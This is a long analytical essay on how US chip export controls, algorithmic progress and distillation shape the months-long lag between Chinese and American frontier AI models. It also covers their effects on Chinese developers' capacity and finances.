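Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He adds that outsiders have typically overestimated these figures.

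backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

A run of 10^26 operations is within China's reach. The example above was about that size and used 20,000 H100s for 70 days, while even the lowest estimate of China's compute is equivalent to almost 2 million H100s. If a Chinese developer knew everything Anthropic knows about training, it could probably find the chips to train most of the same models. A shortage of chips for the final run therefore can't fully explain the American lead.

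Kaplan's employer, Anthropic, has urged Washington to tighten controls on compute for Chinese developers, and argues that doing so could give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. His remark about algorithms is unexpected from someone at a company making that case, which makes it somewhat more credible. But he was writing about how to limit the pace of AI development, not about China, and in the same article he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

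Both of his statements can be true if developers find better algorithms by running experiments on large numbers of chips. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models, the laws that predict how they improve with scale, and reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining results improved unusually fast in 2026, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company credits mainly long-term research and investment in compute. This evidence can't separate the effect of compute from that of talent, though, because the richest companies also hire many of the best researchers. Ho finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

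Some algorithms also help mainly developers who already have a lot of compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) separates improvements that make training more efficient at every scale from those that help mostly at large scales. It measures each by its "compute-equivalent gain", the extra compute needed to get the same improvement without the new method, and checks the results by training small models of two sizes. Epoch AI gives the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, as an example of a method that saves more compute as training runs grow. A developer with few chips gains less from such a method and might never discover it, because its benefits would look small in small experiments.

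Having less computing power has some advantages. It gives a company a strong reason to look for efficient methods, while a company whose training runs cost many times more may prefer methods it knows will work. DeepSeek invented a way to reduce the memory a model needs while answering, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Good ideas also spread quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model of protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several developers followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less compute.

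But American companies read DeepSeek's papers too, and an idea both sides adopt doesn't change the ratio between them. A company that copies a method also has to spend months on a new training run while its rivals move ahead. Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though he admits the evidence is limited.

The lag depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, and estimates of that rate vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. It compares this with an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues of about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. MIRI, a research institute in California, looked at the models that reached each level with the least compute so far, and included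 improvements made after pretraining. The table combines each estimate with compute growth of 2.5-fold a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | g | Lag at 16 to 1 (months) | Added lag if China loses a third of its compute (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.4 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 12.3 | 1.8 |
| 16-fold | 40 | 9.0 | 1.3 |
| 60-fold | 150 | 6.6 | 1.0 |

MIRI's higher figures describe how easily a follower can match an existing model, and some of that ease may come from training on the leader's outputs. Subtracting a further six months for distillation would therefore risk counting it twice. The figures also suggest that catching up may be much easier than IFP's growth rate implies, which would be a different explanation for why Chinese models are less than 13 months behind.

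A more basic objection is that extra compute may eventually add very little capability. MIT IDE (2026), a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, summarises work which finds that returns to scaling diminish in training and inference, so the gap between high-budget and low-budget systems eventually shrinks. If so, governments can't rely on restricting hardware alone. That gap is in performance, though, and it can shrink while the follower's lag in months grows, because the follower needs longer to cover even a small remaining distance when progress slows. A two-year lead could then matter less to users than a six-month lead does today.

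### Whether more chips can replace better ones

Jensen Huang argues that China could simply use four or ten times as many chips, with cheap energy to run them, and the arithmetic of his argument is sound. If Chinese developers had ten times as much compute, a 16-fold disadvantage would shrink to 1.6-fold, and the lag the formula gives would fall from 13 months to about two. Huang is also probably right that China has enough compute to train a model near the frontier, given Kaplan's figure of 10^26 operations.

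Chinese AI chips do only 10% to 30% as much computing per watt as imported ones, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate reported by the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. A Chinese operator using them therefore needs roughly three to ten times as much electricity for the same work, which China, with its abundant power, can supply more easily than most countries. But each unit of compute also requires two to four times as much capital spending, which cheap electricity does little to reduce.

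Getting enough chips is the greater difficulty. The Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17-fold by 2027. Even at the present ratio, Huawei would have to make about 30 million to 47 million chips to match the computing power of Nvidia's 2026 output, which is 20 to 30 times as many as Epoch AI expects it to make. Huang also said that China manufactures 60% of the world's "mainstream chips", but ChinaTalk notes that this category includes car and washing machine chips, which are useless for training AI.

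Huawei's Horinger data centre already has plenty of power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that up to 286 megawatts are available for AI equipment. But they expect the campus to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

Weaker chips could help most with reinforcement learning, because a developer can generate thousands of separate attempts at a problem on machines that hardly need to communicate. But World Journal reports that servers with Huawei's 910B or 910C chips produce only a sixth to a third as many tokens a day as servers with Nvidia's H800. A developer would need three to six Huawei servers to match one H800 server, and it would also need those machines to serve paying customers.

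## How far Chinese models trail, and how much the controls explain

American developers' advantage in compute should, on its own, put their models about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones, but most measurements show a lead of three to seven months. Part of the difference comes from how evaluators measure the lead, and part from methods that let Chinese developers do more with fewer chips.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

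The most thorough measurements use the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes, as scaling01 explains, that each model has a single underlying level of capability and that each benchmark, or standard set of test questions and tasks, has a difficulty and a slope:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how fast scores rise with capability. Epoch AI chooses the values that best fit all the scores it has collected, which lets it compare models that took different tests.

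Epoch AI measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and finding the last date on which the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 through 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier.

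A newer Epoch AI analysis compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones. Between January and late May 2026, the open models were four months behind on average. The analysis counts an open model as having caught up if its score is within the margin of error. The gap would be six months if the open model had to score higher outright.

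The average difference in that period was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress. The same scores give a gap of four, six or seven months, depending on how the gap is defined.

The gap narrowed in July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. scaling01 calculated from the first test results that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. A later comparison in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, scores K3 at 158 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163. That five-point gap equals about four months of progress at the recent rate.

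### Why other measures disagree

Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, where scaling01 found a gap of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Short programming problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through several steps with software tools, make up 58% of the index, and K3 is good at both. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute responded to K3's results with a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

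By late 2026 the same index showed a wide gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model. But Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives 60 points on an earlier version to GLM-5.3, which Zhipu (Z.ai) released in August. If 47 is now the best Chinese score, the new tests must have lowered GLM-5.3's score by at least 13 points. American models did improve that autumn, but comparing scores from the two versions can't show how much the gap grew.

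Human-preference rankings make the gap look very small. On the Arena website, people see answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they like better. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index used these ratings to put the American lead at 2.7%, according to The Next Web (2026). The headline of Rogelberg (2026), *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, reflects how many people understood the figure. Heffernan gives the underlying ratings as 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance.

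A percentage gap between these ratings means little because, like chess ratings, they have no natural zero. A 39-point lead means people prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Epoch AI notes that voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini about as often, although GPT-5 mini is much worse on some benchmarks. Most people's everyday questions are too easy to show the difference between the two models.

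Results also vary by subject. The Decoder reports that K3 came first in a preference ranking for website code, ahead of every American model. K3 scored about 39% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%. When Moonshot announced K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks. Of these, 24 test vision or agent skills, and none test hacking, the skill governments care about most.

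Government evaluators have concentrated on hacking. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Clark adds that the gap is somewhat longer on tests that require a model to carry out a long attack. Heffernan reports that a joint American and British assessment found K3 well below the latest American models in hacking.

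Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* reports Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the same model six to seven months behind across a wider set of hacking tests.

| Measure | Period | Chinese or open-weight models' lag |
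|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| scaling01, using Epoch AI's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, using Artificial Analysis | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking | mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
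| Barry, hacking | autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Even the better measures probably understate the gap. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. American companies also hold back some of their best models for a while. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk adds two months to the measured gap for such delays, which would make it about nine months. The shortfall from the predicted 13 months that remains to be explained would then be four months rather than six.

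### Efficient design

DeepSeek's models show how much computation a developer can save through design. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, most of them divided among many small "experts". Only a few experts are used for each token, so each token involves only 37 billion parameters and takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that using all of them would.

V3 also saves memory. As a language model generates text, it stores data about every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. V3 compresses this data, so a chip has less to hold and fetch. DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than 16-bit ones.

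According to 80,000 Hours, DeepSeek claimed to have trained the model for $6 million. That figure covered the cost of renting chips for the final training run, but not salaries or earlier experiments.

R1, which followed in January 2025, added a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. Developers had often trained a second large model to judge how well the first was doing. DeepSeek instead had its model write a group of answers to each question and compared each answer with the rest of the group:

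Advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The second model is no longer needed, which saves the memory and computation it would have used.

DeepSeek's more recent work reduces the computation needed to process long texts. Normally a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. With sparse attention, a quick first pass picks out the earlier tokens that seem relevant, and the model fully compares only those. V4, DeepSeek's 2026 flagship, uses this method and further compresses the data the model stores about earlier tokens. The reduction matters most for agents, which may have to track hundreds of pages of code.

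Epoch AI's data suggest that DeepSeek builds capable models with relatively little compute. It trained the September 2025 version of V3 with about 3.8 × 10^24 operations, roughly a seventeenth of Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5. The model scored 5 points less than GPT-5, a gap of about five months of progress, whereas the lag formula would predict more than a year. Good design may not be the whole explanation, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers will also look efficient on this measure. American companies can also copy the designs that DeepSeek publishes, so design alone is unlikely to have kept the gap small for years.

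### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to a strong model, records its answers and trains another model to imitate them. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about Chinese developers that distill American models without permission, often through fake accounts or resellers.

The simplest way to use a stronger model is to imitate it. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes several others. A developer can extract the model's step-by-step reasoning, use the model to remove errors from training data, or have it grade another model's work during reinforcement learning. Some grading takes a very capable model, such as judging whether a program still works properly after it has been translated into another programming language.

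Distillation can greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow task. Hindustan Times reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's best model. Smaller models benefit less. In figures collected by Epoch AI, DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

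Anthropic has published the most detailed allegations. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Senate testimony by Toner (2026). In September it reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. It attributed 151 million of them, collected over three months, to Alibaba. OpenAI has also accused Chinese companies by name and describes a "maturing ecosystem" of evasion. Google reported similar activity, including one campaign of over 100,000 prompts, but didn't name anyone.

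CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, far more than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1. SCSP attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. If its exchanges were of average length, DeepSeek would have collected 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens. Unless DeepSeek had many more accounts that Anthropic missed, or relied on other companies' models, copying explains much less of its progress than of MiniMax's.

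Several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware, and China's embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique, though they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, described in the same article, shows companies and universities training on American models' output. The practice is therefore well documented, but the firms and Anthropic disagree about who did it on a huge scale and by deception.

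Not every Chinese developer works this way. The newsletter Interconnected, whose author had visited most of the leading laboratories, objected to blaming the whole country for what three companies had allegedly done, although Anthropic has since accused others. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly argued that copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would make it hard to overtake Claude.

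IFP estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months that Chinese developers should lose through lack of compute. Halving the lag in the formula means reducing the compute ratio to its square root, so the number of chips that would have the same effect depends on the ratio. At 16 to 1, distillation helps as much as having four times as many chips, but at 7 to 1 it would help only as much as having about 2.6 times as many.

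Epoch AI reaches a similar answer by looking at how much compute distilled models save. It guesses the gain is several-fold but less than tenfold. Both estimates draw on the same experiments with R1, so their agreement provides less support than two independent estimates would. Another analyst, Saif Khan, told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

Others doubt that anyone knows how much distillation contributes to Chinese models. In testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve models only so far, and that Chinese researchers have made real innovations that their American colleagues recognise. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict it.

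Properly measuring how much the copied data helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without that data, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is inconclusive. Chinese models do better on programming tests than on abstract puzzles, perhaps because programming skill is easier to copy. But developers short of chips would also have good reason to concentrate on programming, since customers pay for it.

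Distillation reduces the need for chips but doesn't remove it. A developer still has to train the new model, which Epoch AI expects will need its own reinforcement learning to reason well in many different settings.

### Following is cheaper than leading

Being second has advantages besides copying answers. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and meets less wind. When OpenAI released the first reasoning model, its rivals learned that the approach worked and could stop spending compute on alternatives. Followers can also hire people who know the methods, read what the leader publishes, and wait for data to get cheaper. American developers pay high prices for new sets of practice tasks for reinforcement learning, which the sellers often offer to others for much less a few months later.

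Chinese developers have sometimes followed American ones in choosing what to work on. A source told AI Under Heaven that DeepSeek would probably be developing self-driving cars if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without all these advantages. That estimate is based largely on IFP's, so it is not independent evidence. A fast follower also depends on the leader's pace, and can stay a few months behind for years without being close to overtaking it.

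### Rival causes of the gap

Chinese developers have less money as well as fewer chips. American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, 23 times as much as Chinese companies, although Heffernan notes that Chinese government funds complicate the comparison. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese developers would probably buy fewer chips than American ones even without export controls.

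The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. It also cites reports that these companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. Together, the higher price and lower spending would give Chinese companies about 16% as much compute. At the growth rate implied by IFP's estimate, the higher price adds about two months to the lag, and the lower spending adds about six and a half.

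Two months probably understates the controls' effect, because they also reduce spending by preventing companies from buying chips. The H200 applications that BIS returned to ByteDance and Alibaba suggest that both had the money and the need for them. If the controls caused all of the lower spending too, they would account for almost nine months of lag, before counting any help from distillation. But Beijing has kept out many H200s that Washington was willing to license, so some of the shortage is China's own choice.

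The controls may help American developers too. American cloud companies can't get enough chips to meet demand, and 80,000 Hours argues that most chips withheld from China therefore go to American customers. If so, the controls raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute both by increasing American supply and by reducing China's.

Talent is another possible cause. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic. Qian notes that researchers also prefer laboratories with enough chips to test their ideas. The controls may therefore make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit, so some of the gap that seems to come from a lack of talent may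 be due to limited compute.

Data is less likely to explain the gap in basic training, since developers in both countries rely mostly on the same public internet. But American companies have an advantage in the specialised data used in later training. Qian describes the Chinese industry that produces this data as at a very early stage. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that shortages of chips and good data led some laboratories to distil Claude "just to be fast".

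### What Chinese executives say about chips

Chinese executives have often described chips as a serious limit. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese publication Waves in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. He said serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

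Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie of Zhipu has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Executives who make such statements may want to lower expectations or win support from Beijing. But a company doesn't usually benefit from telling customers and investors that it is falling behind, which makes the statements more believable.

Liang also saw a problem that more chips wouldn't solve. In the same interview, he said China would always be a follower unless it moved from imitation to original work.

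### Whether the gap moved with the rules

If the controls were the main cause of the gap, it should grow some time after they tighten and shrink some time after they loosen. The record since 2023 doesn't clearly show this pattern. SCSP read approximate values off Epoch AI's chart and found an American lead of about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. The gap therefore shrank sharply after BIS closed the H800 loophole in late 2023.

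The delay between buying chips and releasing a model partly explains why the gap narrowed despite the controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia had sold legally before the 2023 rule took effect. Heim says errors in the original controls enabled DeepSeek's rise. The gap was also unusually large in 2023 because Chinese developers had only recently begun to build models like ChatGPT, so they would probably have caught up somewhat under any rules.

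The gap then grew by 6 points by November 2025. The US government stopped sales of the H20 in April and agreed to license them again in July, but three months without new H20s can hardly explain that growth. Improvements in American reasoning models are a more likely cause.

If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to the November 2026 rule on remote access to rented chips, because Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation in the same autumn. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine months. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%.

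Comparing companies might help separate the effect of chip access from that of distillation. ByteDance depends heavily on rented chips but has banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models, so any slowdown at the company would suggest that limited access to chips was the cause. The test would be rough, because ByteDance has more money than most Chinese developers and may obtain an exemption for some of its data centres.

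### Whether the controls have failed

After R1 came out, Jensen Huang and many others said that the controls had failed. Kimi K3 strengthened this argument. If a company with restricted access to chips can produce one of the best models in the world, the controls don't seem very effective. Some critics go further and argue that scarcity made Chinese developers better. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank, describes how export restrictions and tighter finance pushed these developers to come up with their own innovations.

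The chip shortage probably encouraged some of DeepSeek's efficient methods, but that doesn't mean it helped Chinese AI overall. A developer with efficient methods can do even more with extra chips. Chinese companies have applied for licences, rented data centres abroad and, in some cases, allegedly bought smuggled hardware. They would have little reason to do this if the shortage helped them.

Anthropic argues that the controls have been very successful, and that Chinese developers stay close only through talent, loopholes and distillation. Anthropic competes with those developers and would gain from tighter rules. Its argument is also hard to disprove, because supporters can attribute a large gap to the controls and a small one to loopholes.

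Heim wrote in 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. He argued that the controls would still be worth having because they limit how widely China can use AI. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models were still months behind at the end of the year.

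## What the controls do to developers' businesses

A Chinese developer can release a model almost as good as the best American ones and still earn little from it, because every answer it sells uses chip time. Mint argued in the summer of 2025 that a shortage of chips for inference, not training, limited the growth of China's AI industry. A developer pays for a training run once and can recover the cost from later sales, but if it loses money on each answer, its losses grow as it gains customers.

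### Too few chips for the customers

Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026), the company said that 48 hours of demand had brought it close to its capacity limit. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the leading American models. K3 is unusually large. At one byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, a single copy fills the memory of about 20 H200s. In the same report that said China had caught up, Fedasiuk expected Moonshot to need billions of dollars' worth of chips and energy to serve K3 to millions of people a month.

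Zhipu rationed its coding service for much of 2026. Traffic to its GLM-4.7 model rose fivefold early in the year, mostly from programmers in the United States and other Western countries, and the company cut new sign-ups by 80%, according to PurePC's *Amerykańscy programiści masowo przechodzą na chiński model GLM-4.7 firmy Zhipu AI*. When it launched GLM-5 in February, it gave the highest-paying subscribers access first and slowed service for the next tier at busy times. It also raised prices by 30% in China and by more than 100% abroad, and the new plans still sold out. UDN's *陸AI大模型智譜就GLM Coding Plan出問題致歉 並推補償方案* reports that Zhipu apologised and offered some customers refunds.

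Zhipu lifted its limit on subscriptions on 31 July, after expanding its data centres (吕, 2026, *扩建算力数据中心后，智谱GLM Coding Plan开放订阅*). By September, the middle tier of its coding plan cost 538 yuan (about $80) a month, up from 149 yuan (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firm opens online store to sell coding subscriptions*).

DeepSeek has used prices to ration its chips. In August 2026 it more than quadrupled its peak-hour prices "to allocate resources more reasonably" and set off-peak prices at half the new peak level (NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times* (2026)). This gives customers who can wait a reason to use chips that would otherwise sit idle.

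DeepSeek may have raised its prices for other reasons. A researcher quoted in *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, thinks DeepSeek may no longer need very low prices to attract users. Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* adds that the old price began as a temporary discount. But if DeepSeek only wanted more revenue, it would have less reason to charge double when its chips are busiest.

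Large Chinese companies ration chips too. In November 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company couldn't install servers as fast as demand was growing. ServerNews reports that Alibaba gave priority to customers who bought many of its cloud services over those who only rented GPUs for simple inference.

American cloud companies also have more demand than their chips can meet, so the controls aren't the only cause of these shortages. But an American company can order as many of Nvidia's best chips as it can afford and wait for delivery, while a Chinese one has to find a legal substitute, a licensed supplier or a smuggler.

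### Later releases

Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation. The remote-access rule had been in force for only a week by then, so it probably explains little of the delay up to that point. The person also thought the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime, Zhipu has released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's size.

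Moonshot is more exposed to the rule because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so K4 would normally appear around January 2027. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that K4 might not arrive until around the middle of 2027. The same person said that if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing, the usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more.

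Moonshot may not lose all of it. The company is looking for chips to rent in Europe. The rule applies there too, so Moonshot would need either a licensed supplier or a cluster below the limit of about 750 H100s. It has already scrapped a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

Kyle Chan, the researcher who testified to Congress on distillation, told Lin that defences against distillation will soon delay updates to existing models, because developers use other models' answers mainly in the later stages of training. He said limits on remote access slow the release of new flagships, which depend on large pretraining runs. If he is right, the November rule will mainly affect whether K4 and its rivals arrive on time in 2027.

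A developer that releases a model late can lose investors as well as customers. Zhipu's shares fell 28% on the Friday after a rival released K3, a better model, and another 20% on the Monday, a total loss of about 42%. MiniMax lost about a quarter of its value over the same two days. Neither company had announced bad news that could easily explain such a fall.

### Why scarcity favours open-weight release

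A developer without enough chips to serve its customers can publish its model and let other companies run it, including American hosting companies that can buy as much Nvidia hardware as they can afford. Mint pointed out in 2025 that users could get DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 through Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts models, even if DeepSeek and Moonshot had few chips themselves.

Open release brings other benefits. Outside programmers adapt the model to new tasks. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that the best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests. Governments that don't want to depend on a foreign company also like being able to run the model themselves.

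Jin and colleagues also looked for a link between American restrictions and open-source activity by counting "forks", copies of a software project that programmers make to modify it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of Chinese-associated language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American-associated ones. The difference was largest around export controls.

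That pattern fits the idea that scarcity encourages openness but doesn't prove it. Interest in language models was rising quickly throughout the period, and forks measure what programmers do with released models, not why companies release them. Beijing was also already promoting open-source software in its five-year plan before the October 2022 controls.

The drawback of open release is that other companies can sell the developer's model without paying for it. A hosting company that runs GLM or Kimi didn't pay to train the model, so it can charge little more than the cost of its chips and electricity, and the developer has to compete with that price. The Wire China describes a Singaporean start-up, Alteredverse, that uses Alibaba's open Qwen models to build characters for virtual worlds. It pays Alibaba for cloud servers but would owe nothing for the models even if it ran them on Alibaba's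 machines.

Chinese developers have looked for ways to earn more from their models. MiniMax released a model under a licence meant to give it a share of the proceeds from especially profitable uses. Alibaba kept some of its best Qwen models closed earlier in 2026, then made Qwen 3.8 Max open-weight in August. NDTV Profit's *Alibaba's Profit Dives 75% After Amping Up AI Spending* describes the August release as a return to competing for users over profit. Alibaba can at least sell cloud services to those users, while Moonshot and Zhipu have no cloud business of comparable size.

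The accounts of the two listed start-ups show how little they earn:

- **Zhipu** had revenue of 954 million yuan (about $140 million) in the first half of 2026, five times as much as a year earlier, and lost 2 billion yuan, according to The Standard's *China's Zhipu AI revenue quintuples in first half, loss narrows* (2026). Its revenue was about 30% below the average analyst forecast, Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* reports.
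- **MiniMax** had revenue of $116.6 million and an adjusted loss of $293 million. MiniMax (2026) gives its gross margin as 17.9%, which means that the direct cost of providing its services took about 82 cents of every dollar of sales.

Doubling both companies' half-year revenue gives a little over $500 million a year. Anthropic's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. Chip shortages can't explain all of the difference, because Chinese developers also undercut one another's prices and give away models that American companies would charge for.

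### Companies with other income

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can survive a chip shortage that might ruin a start-up. Hindustan Times reports that they probably hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips and are first in line for the best Chinese ones. They also make money from shopping, advertising and games.

Tencent made a net profit of 63.6 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. Its figures in The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026) imply that it prepaid about 86 billion yuan (some $13 billion) for computing that quarter. That is roughly 90 times what Zhipu earned in half a year.

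Tencent expects the remote-access rule to affect its research more than its sales. Its president, Martin Lau, said the rule would probably slow development of the next model. But Tencent's cloud business mostly runs finished models, and its strategy chief told analysts that running them now takes a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips (The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*).

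Alibaba expects a bigger effect on its business. Its revenue from AI cloud and computing services grew 53% in the September quarter (The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*). Wu now expects cloud growth of 30% to 45% in the next financial year because of the new rule. He told analysts that computing may be scarcest in China in 2027 and 2028, and that Alibaba may lower its 20-gigawatt data centre target (HK01's *阿里巴巴業績會* (2026)). Alibaba hasn't changed its longer-term goal of $100 billion in annual cloud sales to outside customers.

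Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Fong warns in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* that manufacturing, packaging and software are still formidable obstacles for such chips.

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax have no such businesses to support them. They lose money and need to keep releasing models to raise more. Ivan Su of Morningstar, a financial-services firm, told Hindustan Times that stalling is "an existential risk" for them. MiniMax had $1.3 billion in cash at the end of June, which would cover a little over two years of losses at the latest rate. If it had to wait a year between major models, it could spend almost half of that before it had anything new to show investors.

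The four start-ups aren't equally vulnerable. DeepSeek raised 50 billion yuan in June from backers including a state AI fund and Tencent, then sought as much again, according to City News Service's *DeepSeek Hikes API Price Amid Rising Demand, Seeks US$7.4b Funding*. Zhipu has been building a one-gigawatt data centre with only Chinese chips, so it has more practice with them than Moonshot, which is only now planning to approach Chinese chipmakers about training.

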